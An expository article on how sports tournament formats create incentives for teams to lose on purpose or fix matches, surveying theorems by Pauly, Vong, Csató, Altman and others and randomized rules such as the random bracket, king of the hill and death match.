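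### The theorems of Pauly and Vong

Pauly (2014), in *Can strategizing in round-robin subtournaments be avoided?*, asked whether a better second phase could solve the problem. The first phase consists of round-robin groups from which the top two teams advance. The competition as a whole should meet three conditions:

- Symmetry: a team is no better off in one group than in another.
- Condorcet consistency: a team that beats every other team wins the title.
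- Strategyproofness: no team can improve its prospects by losing a match on purpose.

Pauly proved that no second phase meets all three conditions. According to the University of Groningen's *Losing at the World Cup could be an advantage* (2014), he translated the formats and conditions into formulas and had a computer check part of the proof. Schneider and colleagues locate the problem in the group stage. One obstacle is that even if the second phase ignored who finished first and who finished second, a team could still throw a match to influence which rival advanced with it.

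An organiser could give up Condorcet consistency by drawing lots for the title among the qualifiers. Only qualification would then matter, and losing never helps a team to qualify. But an undefeated team might miss the title, and the organiser would have no knockout matches to sell. Giving up symmetry would make a team's chances depend on its group, which is hard to defend when a draw assigns the groups. Most organisers in effect give up strategyproofness and hope that teams seldom have a reason to lose.

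In *Strategic manipulation in tournament games*, Vong (2017) varied the number of qualifiers instead. Players in the model compete in groups over several stages and want to get as far as possible. They don't mind exerting effort, so they hold back only for strategic reasons. Vong proved that allowing only the top player in each group to advance is necessary and sufficient to prevent manipulation. If only one player advances, that player always enters the next stage as group winner and cannot change opponents by losing. If two advance, the group order may no longer reflect strength, and a player may prefer the opponent that comes with second place.

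Letting only group winners advance would have halved the number of teams in the knockout stage of the 2022 World Cup from 16 to eight. Csató and Gyimesi (2026), in *Match classification in the last round of four-team round-robin tournaments*, also warn that many teams would have nothing to play for in their last matches. Those teams may not try hard, so this remedy removes one threat to honest effort but creates another.

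### Results carried into a later stage

In the 2012 Olympic badminton tournament, losing improved a pair's prospects, but the pair still had to win its next match. In some other formats, losing guarantees a benefit. One such format has two group stages and carries over results between teams that advance together, but drops results against eliminated teams. *On the design of multi-stage tournaments when some results are carried over* (Csató, 2017) shows with three teams how this rule can reward a loss.

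Suppose A, B and C form a group from which two teams advance. A beats B 4–0, B beats C 2–0, and C beats A 1–0. Each team has one win, so goal difference decides the order: A has +3, C has −1 and B has −2. A and C advance, and A carries over its defeat by C. If A beats B by only 2–0, the goal differences are +1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C. A and B then advance, and A carries over its win against B. A is therefore better off beating B by two goals than by four.

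Poland was in this position at the 2014 European Men's Handball Championship, where three of the four teams in each group advanced. Before the last day, France had four points, Serbia and Russia had two each, and Poland, which had lost to Serbia and France, had none. Poland had to beat Russia to advance. If Serbia then lost to France, Poland, Serbia and Russia would have two points each, and the goal differences in their matches with one another would decide which one was eliminated. A Polish win by one or two goals would eliminate Serbia, and a win by four or more would eliminate Russia. Poland would carry two points into the next round if Russia advanced with it but none if Serbia did, so it had a reason to limit its winning margin.

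Poland led 23–18 in the 52nd minute and won 24–22. Serbia lost to France later that day and was eliminated. The format gave Poland a motive to ease off at Serbia's expense, but the score does not prove that it did, since teams often lose part of a lead.

Csató proves that a format of this kind is open to manipulation whenever it carries over some results from a group and drops others. Carrying over either all the results or none removes the problem. Keeping them all can make the second round less exciting, because teams start it further apart. Csató therefore also tested carrying over half of all the points. In simulations of the handball world championship, this barely affected how well the format selected strong teams or how balanced it was. It seems to be a remedy with little downside, although teams would keep points won against eliminated opponents.

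Dagaev and Sonin describe a similar flaw in Europe's qualifying groups for the 2014 World Cup. The organisers compared second-placed teams from different groups after removing their results against sixth-placed teams. A team that was certain to finish second and had already beaten the bottom team could therefore gain by losing the return match, because the loss might lift the bottom team to fifth, and the earlier win would then count.

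### Barbados against Grenada

In a qualifying match for the 1994 Caribbean Cup, Barbados gained by scoring an own goal. It needed to beat Grenada by two goals to advance, while Grenada would advance even if it lost by one. If the score was level after 90 minutes, the teams would play up to 30 minutes of extra time. The first goal in extra time would end the match and count as two.

Barbados led 2–0 until Grenada scored in the 83rd minute, which left Barbados only a few minutes to find another goal. In the 87th minute, Barbados put the ball into its own net because a 2–2 draw would give it an extra half-hour, in which any goal would give it the margin it needed.

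Grenada would then advance by either winning or losing 3–2, so it needed one goal at either end. Barbados defended both goals for the rest of the 90 minutes, then scored in extra time and advanced.

Barbados wanted to win the match, but it faced the same incentive problem as a team that loses on purpose, because a worse score gave it a better chance of advancing. FIFA, football's world governing body, did not punish Barbados, and Csató agrees because the players were seeking the best outcome under the rules and harmed no third team. FIFA was harsher in 1998, when Indonesia's Mursyid Effendi deliberately scored an own goal against Thailand. Both teams were already in the semi-finals, where the group winner would have to travel to play the hosts, Vietnam. FIFA fined both teams and banned Effendi from international football for life.

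### Places shared among several competitions

A team can also gain by losing when two competitions award places in a third. Dagaev and Sonin give an example with two round-robins between the same four teams. The winner of each earns a place in an international competition, and if one team wins both, the spare place goes to the runner-up in the first.

Suppose the first round-robin produces the four-team table, with A ahead of B because A won their match. In the second round-robin, A must beat B in the last match to finish above C. If B wins that match, A and C take the two places and B gets nothing. If B loses, A wins both competitions and B gets the spare place.

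Dagaev and Sonin prove that no rule for reallocating spare places can prevent this. Their theorem applies to two or more round-robins with at least four teams, more teams than places, and any monotone ranking method. They construct a set of results like those above, in which a team qualifies if it loses a certain match but not if it wins. The problem comes from combining the competitions, since each is monotone on its own.

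European football usually combined a league with a knockout cup. In Russia in 2012, the top two in the league qualified for the Champions League, and the next three and the cup winner qualified for the less valuable Europa League. If the cup winner finished in the top two, its Europa League place went to the losing cup finalist. If the cup winner finished third, fourth or fifth, the place went to the sixth-placed team.

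With one league match left and the cup final still to come, Lokomotiv Moscow was sixth and due to play Spartak Moscow. Suppose that Dynamo Moscow beat Rubin in the cup final and won its last league match, and that Rubin drew its own. Lokomotiv would finish sixth whatever it did, but its result would determine who got the last place:

| Lokomotiv against Spartak | Second in the league | Dynamo enters | Last Europa League place |
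|---|---|---|---|
| Win or draw | Dynamo | Champions League | Rubin, as losing finalist |
| Loss | Spartak | Europa League | Lokomotiv, as sixth |

Lokomotiv never faced this choice because Rubin won the cup. A simple remedy is to give all spare places to the league, and Dagaev and Sonin prove that no team can then gain by losing in a league and a cup combined. *Misaligned incentives in sports* (2024) reports that entry to the Europa League had this flaw until the 2014/15 season, and that the Nations League, another European competition, has since created new incentives to lose. For example, *Quantifying incentive (in)compatibility* (Csató, 2021) notes that in the European qualifiers for the 2022 World Cup, lower-ranked winners of Nations League groups stood to gain if higher-ranked ones succeeded.

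### How much the remedies help

No such simple remedy exists when two teams advance from each group, so Csató measured how often teams would have the opportunity to gain by losing at the 2022 World Cup. The organisers had paired the eight groups, and the winner of each group met the runner-up of the paired group. One group in each pair played its last matches first, so before their own last matches, teams in the other group knew which opponent they would face if they finished first or second.

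Csató simulated the tournament a million times, with each team's strength based on its past results. A pair of groups offered an opportunity if the winner of the earlier group was weaker than its runner-up and the winner of the later group could drop to second by conceding one to five extra goals in its last match. On average, 25.6% of the pairs did, about one of the four in each tournament.

These figures describe the incentive to lose, not what teams actually do. A team may refuse to lose, or it may consider the rest of the draw as well as its next opponent. The simulation also leaves out teams that act on a guess about how an unfinished group will end. Attempts to lose are hard to identify because resting players looks much the same. Csató and Gyimesi report that Brazil, which had already qualified for the next round in 2022, made ten changes and lost to Cameroon. Brazil would have dropped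 to second in its group if Switzerland had scored one more goal against Serbia. Norway also made ten changes against France in 2026, and its coach said he "could not care too much about that game now".

Csató tested two changes that the organisers could make immediately after the draw. They could relabel the groups, which alters the pairs and the order in which they finish, or change which teams meet in the last round of each group. With random labels and schedules, the probability was 26.0%, and the best combination reduced it only to 23.2%. The effect was larger, a 30% reduction, on a measure that gives more weight to an opportunity when the gap between the two possible opponents is wide and the team needs to concede few goals. The changes are therefore worth making, even though they leave most of the opportunities in place.

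Playing the last matches of both paired groups at the same time would keep teams from knowing their next opponent, but Csató considers this commercially unrealistic. Another proposal would let the winners of paired groups play each other if both preferred to, and Csató reports that it could greatly reduce the temptation to lose. Letting the best teams choose their opponents would also help, but it would either lengthen the World Cup or require further restrictions that make it less fair, and the last teams to play would have an advantage.

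The 48-team format of the 2026 World Cup gave teams another reason to finish second. Eight group winners met third-placed teams in the first knockout round, but those who won then played one another. Qi (2026), in *A Four-Section Bracket for the 48-team World Cup*, points out that up to four runners-up could reach the quarter-finals without meeting a group winner. Qi proposes dividing the 12 groups into four sections and giving two group winners in each a protected route. This would make winning a group more valuable, but two or three teams would still advance from each group, so by Vong's theorem some incentive to lose would remain.

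## When two teams fix their match

A monotone rule does not protect against two teams fixing their match, as A and C could on the four-team table when the leaders draw lots. Ding and Weinberg (2021), in *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules in the Probabilistic Setting*, give the example of e-sports, where one company may sponsor two teams and want either of them to win the prize. Some rules make such deals less profitable, but no rule that always chooses an undefeated team as the winner can prevent them entirely.

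### Why no Condorcet-consistent rule is safe

Suppose three teams form a cycle and each beat everyone else. Their chances of the title add up to at most one. Each team belongs to two of the three pairs, so the joint chances of the pairs add up to at most two, and some pair has a joint chance of at most two thirds. In every pair, one team lost only to the other. If the other team had thrown that match, the first would be undefeated, and a Condorcet-consistent rule would make it champion with certainty. The pair with the smallest joint chance can therefore gain at least one third.

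This argument, from Schneider and colleagues, applies to any competition with three or more teams, even if the rule treats them unequally. They add that such cycles occur at the highest levels of professional sport, and cite tennis as an example.

The gain is larger if the rule always names a definite champion. In the same cycle, two of the three teams then have no chance of the title, but they can make one of them champion by fixing their match. *Nonmanipulable Selections from a Tournament* (Altman, Procaccia and Tennenholtz, 2009) uses this argument to prove that no such rule for three or more teams is both Condorcet-consistent and safe from manipulation by pairs.

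Ordinary tie-breaks have the same problem. On the four-team table, both the head-to-head result and the Sonneborn–Berger score put A ahead of B. If B throws its match to C, then A and C lead with two wins each. C beat A and has a Sonneborn–Berger score of 3 against A's 2, so C takes the title. The chance that B or C wins rises from zero to one, and B gives up no chance of the title, since it was going to finish second.

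### Asking for less fairness

Altman and colleagues next replaced Condorcet consistency with a much weaker condition, that every team must win on at least one table. With three teams, no definite rule meets even this condition and is safe from pairs. For every other number of teams, such a rule exists, and it can also be monotone. One version for four teams looks only at A's matches against B and C:

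- If A beat both, A wins the title.
- If A lost only to B, B wins.
- If A lost only to C, C wins.
- If A lost to both, D wins.

Reversing the match between A and B moves the title either between A and B, which leaves their joint chance unchanged, or between C and D, which does not help A or B. The same reasoning applies to the match between A and C, and no other match matters. With more teams, if A loses to both B and C, a similar rule chooses among the remaining teams. (Competitions whose size is a multiple of three need a separate construction for six teams.)

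The rule is safe but absurd, because D can lose all three of its matches and still win the title over an undefeated B. Altman and colleagues searched by computer and found 146 rules for four teams that are monotone, are safe from pairs and give every team some way to win. By their theorem, under each of these rules there is at least one table where an undefeated team does not win the title. They also considered teams that would lose on purpose to help a third team win. Only rules that name the same champion whatever the results are safe from that.

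*Nonmanipulable Randomized Tournament Selections* (Altman and Kleinberg, 2010) extends the question to rules that choose the winner by lottery. One such rule picks a match at random and gives the title to the team that won it. Two teams cannot raise their combined chance of the title by fixing the match between them, because one of them wins it either way. But with n teams, an undefeated team has won only n − 1 of the n(n − 1)/2 matches, so its chance of the title is 2/n, or one in ten in a league of 20.

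Other safe lotteries give an undefeated team a higher chance of winning, but the three-team cycle limits how high it can be. Suppose a safe rule guarantees an undefeated team a probability q of winning. Any pair in the cycle could make one of its members undefeated by fixing their match, so each pair must already have a joint chance of at least q. The three joint chances add up to at most two, so q is at most two thirds.

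Altman and Kleinberg used linear programming to find the highest possible q for small competitions. With six teams it is about 0.62 if someone must win and about 0.65 if the title can stay vacant. With four teams the figures are one half and two thirds. Even under the best of these rules, an undefeated team would miss the title at least a third of the time, and it is hard to imagine a sport accepting that.

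### Partners who refuse any loss

Altman and Kleinberg also considered partners who are less willing to help each other. Their weaker condition, Pareto non-manipulability, rules out only deals in which neither partner's chance of winning falls and at least one partner's chance rises. Several Condorcet-consistent rules meet this condition for pairs. One of them picks the winner at random from the top cycle, which gives each team in the four-team table a chance of one quarter. C would refuse to make A undefeated, because its own chance would fall from one quarter to zero.

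This assumption suits rivals who cannot share the prize, but not teams with the same owner or a team that can pay its opponent to lose. *Toward Fair and Strategyproof Tournament Rules for Tournaments with Partially Transferable Utilities* (Pennock, Schvartzman and Xue, 2024) treats the two assumptions as the ends of a scale of selfishness, with partial sacrifices in between.

### Measuring the gain

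Schneider and colleagues kept Condorcet consistency and asked how small the gain from a fixed match can be. Their measure is the additive bound. A rule is 2-SNM-α if, for any two teams i and j and any two tables T and T′ that differ only in the match between them,

rᵢ(T′) + rⱼ(T′) − rᵢ(T) − rⱼ(T) ≤ α.

SNM stands for "strongly non-manipulable", and the 2 is the size of the coalition, though the definition also allows larger ones. If α is zero, no pair can gain. If α is one, every rule trivially satisfies the condition. The argument from the three-team cycle shows that no Condorcet-consistent rule can have an α below one third.

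A small α is desirable because a smaller gain is easier to deter. If the title is worth $900,000 and α is one third, fixing a match adds at most $300,000 to the pair's expected winnings. The bound covers the worst case, in which the partners know every other result. It treats a rise in their chance of winning from zero to one third the same as a rise from two thirds to one, whereas bounds on the ratio distinguish the two.

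### Three lotteries that reach one third

Three simple procedures are Condorcet-consistent and monotone, and they limit any pair's gain from fixing their match to one third, the lowest value possible. All three can use the results of the finished round-robin, so the teams do not have to play again.

- **Random knockout bracket.** Place the teams at random in a knockout draw, with byes if their number is not a power of two. The table decides who wins each match.
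- **King of the hill.** If some remaining team beat all the others that remain, it wins. Otherwise, pick a remaining team at random, called the prince, and remove it along with every team it beat. Repeat with the teams that are left.
- **Death match.** Pick two remaining teams at random and remove the one that lost their match. Repeat until one team is left.

Schneider and colleagues proved the bound for the bracket. *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules* (Schvartzman, Weinberg and colleagues, 2019) introduced the king of the hill, and Ding and Weinberg introduced the death match.

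On the four-team table, B wins the bracket that pairs A with C, and A wins the other two. A therefore wins with probability two thirds and B with probability one third.

Under the king of the hill rule, any of the four teams can be the first prince. If A is the prince, A, B and D go out and C wins. If B is the prince, only A remains, so A wins. If C is the prince, C and A go out, and B wins because it beat D. If D is the prince, D and C go out, and A wins because it beat B. A therefore wins with probability one half, and B and C with probability one quarter each.

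The death match starts with one of six equally likely matches. We can find A's chance by looking at who goes out first:

- C loses two of the six matches. Without C, A is undefeated and is sure to win.
- D loses two. The other three teams then form a cycle, and A's chance is one third.
- B loses one. The other three again form a cycle, and A's chance is one third.
- A loses one, to C, and then has no chance.

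A's chance is therefore (2 × 1 + 2 × 1/3 + 1 × 1/3)/6 = 1/2. Dinev and Weinberg (2023) apply the same method to this table in *Tight Bounds on 3-Team Manipulations in Randomized Death Match* and get 5/18 for B, 1/6 for C and 1/18 for D. A and C have a joint chance of 2/3. If C throws its match to A, A is undefeated and their joint chance rises to 1, a gain of exactly 1/3.

The table below compares these rules with others on the four-team example. The caterpillar puts the teams in a random order, and the winner of each match stays on to face the next team. Random removal takes out teams at random until one of the remaining teams has beaten all the others that remain. The last column gives the most that any two teams can gain by reversing the result of their match.

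| Rule | A | B | C | D | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random bracket | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| King of the hill | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Death match | 1/2 | 5/18 | 1/6 | 1/18 | 1/3 |
| Caterpillar | 5/12 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 1/3 |
| Random removal | 5/12 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/12 | 5/12 |
| Lots among the top cycle | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Lots among teams with most wins | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
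| Winner of a random match | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |

The last rule is the only safe one and the only one that is not Condorcet-consistent. The king of the hill does better here than the other Condorcet-consistent rules, but it is not better in general than the bracket or the death match, because all three allow a gain of one third in a three-team cycle.

### Why a pair gains at most one third

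Ding and Weinberg's proof for the death match is the shortest. It compares two runs of the death match with the same random draws, one on the true table and one on the table after u and v fix their match. The runs are identical until a draw picks the match between u and v, so the pair can gain only if that draw comes while the result still matters. Even then, their combined chance of winning rises by at most one, because it is a probability.

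As long as the result still matters, at least two other matches would make it irrelevant if the draw picked one of them first. To see this, count the remaining teams that beat exactly one of u and v:

- If there are none, u and v have the same results against everyone else. Reversing their match only swaps their roles, so their joint chance stays the same and the result no longer matters.
- If there is one, call it w, and suppose it beat u and lost to v. If the draw picks w against u, u goes out before it can meet v. If the draw picks w against v, w goes out, and u and v now have the same results against everyone left.
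- If there are two or more, each of them has a match that would knock out u or v before the two meet.

Every match is equally likely to be drawn, so each draw is at least twice as likely to make the result between u and v irrelevant as to pick their match. Any other draw removes a team, and the same comparison applies to the remaining teams. The match between u and v therefore has at most a one-third chance of being drawn before its result becomes irrelevant, so the gain from fixing it is also at most one third.

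A and C reach this limit on the four-team table. Of the six possible first matches, one is theirs, two (B against C and D against C) would knock out C, and the other three lead to a cycle of three teams. In that cycle, one of the three matches is theirs, and either of the other two would make their result irrelevant. Their match therefore comes up in time with probability 1/6 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/3. Whenever it does, the true result knocks out A and neither team wins the title, while the fixed result makes A champion.

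For the bracket, Schneider and colleagues match each draw in which a fix could help with two in which it could not. Suppose j beats i, and in some draw the two meet but j does not win the title. Among the opponents j would face if it kept winning, let k be the last one that beats j. Swapping i's section of the draw with k's puts k in j's path before i, so j is eliminated without meeting i. Swapping j's section with k's instead ensures that if j reaches i, it can also beat every later opponent, so the pair wins the title without a fix. Some further swaps ensure that no harmless draw is matched twice, so a fix can help in at most a third of all draws.

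In king of the hill, suppose u beat v and the two teams consider reversing that result. We look at the first prince that is either u, v or a team that beat at least one of them. If u and v are the only such teams left, one of them wins the title whatever the result of their match. Otherwise, at least three teams are equally likely to be that prince, and the reversal can help only if that prince is u, because v then survives instead of being eliminated.

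### How small differences between rules matter

The caterpillar resembles the death match and allows the same maximum gain, one third, on the four-team table, but the two differ in larger competitions. Schneider and colleagues study a table in which one team, "superman", beats everyone except "kryptonite", which loses to everyone except superman. The four-team table is the four-team version of this, with A as superman and C as kryptonite. If kryptonite throws its match against superman, superman is undefeated.

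With 20 teams, this deal adds 45 percentage points to the pair's joint chance of winning under the caterpillar, nearly 50 under random removal and 90 if the teams in the top cycle draw lots, but only 5 under the king of the hill. In the caterpillar, superman usually stays on until kryptonite's turn, so kryptonite knocks it out in about half of all orders. In the death match, kryptonite's first opponent is equally likely to be any of the remaining teams, and most of them beat kryptonite.

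Ranking by wins is even worse. Schneider and colleagues consider every rule that chooses the champion from among the teams with the most wins, however it breaks ties. Suppose an odd number of teams, n, stand in a circle and each beats the next (n − 1)/2, so they all have the same number of wins. Each team belongs to two of the n pairs of neighbours, so the pairs' joint chances of winning the title add up to two, and some pair has a joint chance of at most 2/n. If the winner of that pair's match throws it instead, the other team becomes the sole leader and wins the title. The pair's joint chance rises by at least 1 − 2/n, which is more than 90% with 21 teams and approaches one as n grows.

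No tie-break can prevent this, because the fix removes the tie. The five-way tie at the 2023 World Baseball Classic had the same weakness. If that pool had decided a single title, Cuba would have won it on runs allowed per out. But any two of the other four teams could have given the title to one of them by reversing the result of their game, since that team would then have had three wins and every other team at most two.

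A tie among all the teams is unlikely in a large league, so the usual risk is lower than 90%. But large gains are possible without such a tie. On the four-team table, drawing lots between the leaders allows a gain of one half, and the usual tie-breaks allow a gain of one. These rules are vulnerable because a single extra win can turn a team that is level with others into a certain champion. The three lotteries above guarantee the title only to an undefeated team, and few teams are one fixed match away from being undefeated.

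### Keeping out covered teams

Condorcet consistency restricts who can win only when a team is undefeated, so Schvartzman and colleagues require cover-consistency, under which a covered team never wins. This condition is stronger because an undefeated team covers every other team, leaving it as the only possible champion.

The death match fails this test on the four-team table. B covers D, yet D wins with probability 1/18, when A knocks out B, C knocks out A, and D then knocks out C.

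The random bracket can fail when there are eight teams. Suppose team 1 beats only teams 2, 3 and 4, while team 8 beats those three and also team 1, but nobody else. Team 8 covers team 1. Suppose also that team 3 beats team 5, and team 4 beats teams 6 and 7. Now consider this draw:

- In the top half, team 1 beats team 2, team 3 beats team 5, and team 1 then beats team 3.
- In the bottom half, team 4 beats team 6, team 7 beats team 8, and team 4 then beats team 7.

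Team 1 beats team 4 in the final and takes the title without having to face team 8.

The king of the hill rule never has this problem. If u covers v, every team that beat u also beat v, so a prince that removes u also removes v if v is still there. If u is the prince, it removes v as well, so v can never outlast u.

The teams that can win under the king of the hill are exactly the members of the Banks set. A team survives a prince only by beating it, so the princes form a chain in which each beat all those before it, and the champion beat them all. Every other team lost to one of the princes or to the champion, so no team can extend the chain. Conversely, if a chain makes a team a Banks winner, choosing the chain's other members as princes, from the bottom up, leaves that team as champion.

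The stronger fairness condition does not raise the bound for pairs, but it makes each team's chance of winning harder to check. Drawing a champion is quick, but deciding whether a given team had any chance is NP-complete, because it amounts to recognising a Banks winner. A league of 20 teams could compute and publish the chances, but this could become impractical for much larger competitions.

### Is a lottery an acceptable way to name a champion?

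In a three-team cycle, any Condorcet-consistent rule that doesn't use chance lets some pair of teams raise their joint chance of winning the title from zero to one by fixing their match. A suitable lottery limits this gain to one third. An obvious objection is that a champion should win the title on the field, but the lottery affects only tables without an undefeated team.

Sport already accepts some chance. The 2026 Tata Steel rules call for drawing lots if every other tie-break fails, and many knockout cups draw their pairings at random. Such a cup works like the random bracket, except that the teams play only the matches the draw requires. Spectators see a champion win the final, and few would call the result a lottery, even though another draw might have produced a different champion.

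How much two teams gain from a fix can depend on whether they already know the draw. On the four-team table, A and C gain one third if they agree on a fix before the draw. Once they know that they will meet in one semi-final and B and D in the other, the same fix raises their joint chance from zero to one. Schneider and colleagues therefore suggest releasing the bracket as late as possible. They acknowledge that this inconveniences athletes and spectators and may hurt ticket sales, but think it could be practical for events such as Olympic taekwondo, which finish in one day at one venue.

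Prize money, unlike a title or a medal, can be divided, so the organisers don't need a lottery. Altman and Kleinberg point out that they can use the probabilities as shares of the prize. With $18,000 to divide, the death match would pay A $9,000, B $5,000, C $3,000 and D $1,000. For teams that care only about their expected winnings, the incentives are the same as in a lottery, so the bound of one third still applies.

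The objection is strongest for a league that has played every match. Under the king of the hill, B and C have the same chance of the title, although B won twice as many matches and beat C. Under the death match, D could become champion after losing to both leaders. Supporters would have good reason to reject either outcome, and protection against match-fixing probably doesn't justify it. The case for the random bracket is much stronger in a cup, where a random draw is already normal.

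Even under the best lottery, two teams that fix their match can add as much as 1/3 to their combined probability of winning the title. Schneider and colleagues note that an Olympic gold medal can make a career and conclude that deterring match-fixing may require penalties of roughly that size.

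## How much a partner will give up

The random bracket, the king of the hill and the death match all limit the gain from a fixed match to one third, but a deal within this limit can still be worth a lot to the teams involved. On the four-team table, C and D have no chance of the title under the random bracket. If D throws its match to C, D has lost to everyone, and A, B and C form a cycle in which each wins one of the three possible draws. The joint chance of C and D rises from zero to one third, and D gives up no chance of its own.

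Under the additive bound, this deal is no worse than the one between A and C, whose joint chance rises from two thirds to certainty. Two newer measures distinguish the deals. One compares the pair's joint chance after the fix with their chance before it, and the other compares the gain with what the losing team gives up.

### Ratios and sacrifices

The first of these is the multiplicative bound, which Pennock, Schoepflin and Wang (2025) introduced in *Strategyproof Tournament Rules for Teams with a Constant Degree of Selfishness*. A rule is k-MNM-δ if no coalition of up to k teams can multiply its joint chance by more than δ by fixing matches among its members. For two teams i and j, and tables T and T′ that differ only in their match, this means

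rᵢ(T′) + rⱼ(T′) ≤ δ(rᵢ(T) + rⱼ(T)).

With δ = 3/2, a pair with a 2% chance can reach at most 3%, and a pair with no chance must stay at zero. An additive bound of one third would let the first pair reach 35%.

The random bracket has no multiplicative bound, because C and D start with zero probability of winning. King of the hill has no such bound either. In the six-team table used earlier to test independence of losers, G covers V and J covers W, so neither V nor W can win. If V throws its match to W, J no longer covers W, and W wins whenever the first two princes are V and F.

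No Condorcet-consistent rule can have a δ below 3/2. In a three-team cycle, some pair has a joint chance of winning of at most two thirds, and the pair can raise it to one by fixing their match so that one of them beats both other teams.

The other measure is the selfishness parameter λ from *Toward Fair and Strategyproof Tournament Rules for Tournaments with Partially Transferable Utilities*. Pennock, Schvartzman and Xue observe that teams collude less often than the impossibility theorems would suggest. Their reasons are that a team that throws a match risks a penalty, a damaged reputation, and a partner who doesn't share the prize. They therefore assume that a team agrees to lose only if the pair's combined chance of winning the tournament rises by more than λ times the drop in the team's own chance. At λ = 0 the team cares only about the pair's total, and as λ grows it becomes unwilling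 to accept any loss.

A rule is 2-NMλ if no pair with that degree of selfishness would want to fix its match. For a monotone rule, suppose i beats j in T and j beats i in T′. The condition is then

rⱼ(T′) − rⱼ(T) ≤ (λ + 1)(rᵢ(T) − rᵢ(T′)).

The left side is what j gains, and the bracket on the right is what i gives up. At λ = 1, a team values its own chance twice as much as its partner's. Under the death match, if C throws its match to A on the four-team table, C gives up 1/6 and A gains 1/2. The joint gain of 1/3 is twice what C gives up, so C would agree if its λ were below 2.

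Ding and colleagues proved how the three measures are related. A 2-NMλ rule is also 2-MNM-(1 + λ), because the partners cannot give up more than the joint chance they started with. A 2-MNM-δ rule is also 2-SNM-(1 − 1/δ), because the partners' joint chance before the fix was at least 1/δ of their joint chance after it, which is at most one. Both implications also hold for larger coalitions, but neither works in reverse.

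A ratio of 3/2 therefore guarantees the best possible additive bound, one third. But a rule with λ = 1 guarantees only a ratio of 2 and an additive bound of one half, so the best rule by one measure may not be the best by another.

### Paying the team that beat the leader

The three-team cycle also sets a lower limit on λ. Let s be the sum of the three teams' chances of winning the tournament. If any of the three throws its match against the team it beat, that team becomes undefeated. Adding the inequalities for these three deals gives 3 − s ≤ (λ + 1)s. Since s is at most 1, λ must be at least 1.

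Pennock, Schvartzman and Xue conjectured that some monotone and Condorcet-consistent rule reaches this limit for any number of teams. They wrote the conditions as linear inequalities and confirmed by computer that suitable rules exist for up to six teams, but the solutions did not suggest a general rule. Larger cases were difficult to check because six teams have 32,768 possible tables and seven have more than two million.

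With λ = 1, the four-team solutions have to make C at least as likely to win the title as B and D together, which is awkward because both of them beat C. If C throws its match to A, A's chance rises from a to one and C's falls from c to zero, so the inequality requires 1 − a ≤ 2c. Because the four chances add up to one, this means c ≥ b + d. In all the four-team solutions, C's chance is between 5/21 and 1/3 and is higher than B's.

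The same reasoning applies to larger tables in which only kryptonite beats superman. With 20 teams and λ = 1, kryptonite's chance of winning the tournament must be at least as high as the combined chance of the 18 teams other than itself and superman. Kryptonite has lost 18 of its 19 matches, but if its chance is small, it gives up little by making superman champion.

Under older rules, kryptonite has too little to lose. In the death match with 20 teams, kryptonite wins the title with probability 1/190 and superman with probability 9/10. Kryptonite can give up about half a percentage point of its own chance to add ten points to superman's, so it would refuse only if its λ were at least 18. This threshold is n − 2 for n teams. Under random removal with 20 teams, the threshold is 94.5. Under the bracket and the king of the hill, even a completely selfish team may agree, because some teams have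 no chance of winning to give up.

Adding weak teams does not prevent manipulation under the death match or the king of the hill. A team that loses to everyone does not change the others' chances, so any gain available among four teams remains after 16 such teams join.

### Geometric scores

Pennock and colleagues based their first rule on the number of matches each team won. If no team is undefeated, a team with one loss scores 1, a team with two losses scores 1/2, a team with three scores 1/4, and so on. Each team's chance of winning the title is its share of the total score. In the four-team table, A and B score 1 each and C and D score 1/2 each, so their chances are 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

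Reversing a match halves one team's score and doubles the other's. Unless this creates an undefeated team, the pair's joint chance at most doubles. If it creates one, that team previously had one loss and a score of 1. At most three teams can have a single loss, because k such teams play k(k − 1)/2 matches among themselves, each match gives one of them a loss, and they have only k losses in total. The remaining teams' scores are at most 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to less than 1/2. The total is therefore below 3.5, so the pair's chance before the reversal was more than 1/3.5. This proves a multiplicative bound of 3.5 for any number of teams.

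The rule does much worse on selfishness because it ignores whom a team beat. In a 20-team table where the teams between superman and kryptonite fall into a strict order, superman's chance of winning is one third and kryptonite's is about one in 393,000. Kryptonite can give up its chance to make superman certain to win.

Their second rule also rewards wins over strong opponents. It doubles a team's own score and adds the scores of all the teams it beat. A team's chance is this sum divided by 14, plus an equal share of the leftover probability. Dividing by 14 keeps the chances from adding up to more than one. For the four-team table, the sums are 3.5, 3, 2 and 1.5, a total of 10. The remaining 4/14 gives each team another 1/14, so the chances are about 32%, 29%, 21% and 18% for A, B, C and D.

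Now suppose team j lost only to team i. Team i's sum includes j's score of 1, so i has a chance of at least 1/14. Team j counts its own score twice, so it has a chance of at least 2/14. If i throws the match, it gives up at least 1/14 and j gains at most 12/14, so the gain is at most 12 times the sacrifice. When a fix does not create an undefeated team, the gain is at most twice the sacrifice. The rule is therefore 2-NM₁₁. It was the first Condorcet-consistent rule whose λ does not grow with the number of teams.

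Both rules give a team that lost every match a small chance of winning the title. Pennock and colleagues also give a version of the first rule that considers only teams in the top cycle, which raises the multiplicative bound from 3.5 to 5. It is still an open question whether a rule can award the title only to teams in the top cycle and also keep λ constant.

### The death match and the blocker bonus

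In September 2026, Ding and colleagues proved that the existing death match achieves the best possible ratio, 3/2. They use induction on the number of teams and consider which team goes out first. Suppose i would beat j but throws the match. If a third team goes out first, the bound holds for the remaining teams by the induction hypothesis. Throwing the match also makes j less likely to go out first. The pair could therefore exceed the bound only because i's extra loss makes i more likely to go out first and leave j to win.

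If i already had at least two losses, one more loss raises the number of matches that can remove i by at most half, which a ratio of 3/2 allows. If i had no losses, it was certain to win the title before the fix. The remaining case is that i lost only to some team x. If x is undefeated, the pair has no chance with or without the fix. Otherwise, some match can remove x first, which leaves i undefeated and certain to win on the true table. In that case, the bound is loose enough to cover i's extra loss.

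In the four-team table, two pairs reach the limit. C and D can go from 2/9 to 1/3, a gain of 1/9, and A and C can go from 2/3 to 1, a gain of 1/3. The ratio is 3/2 in both cases.

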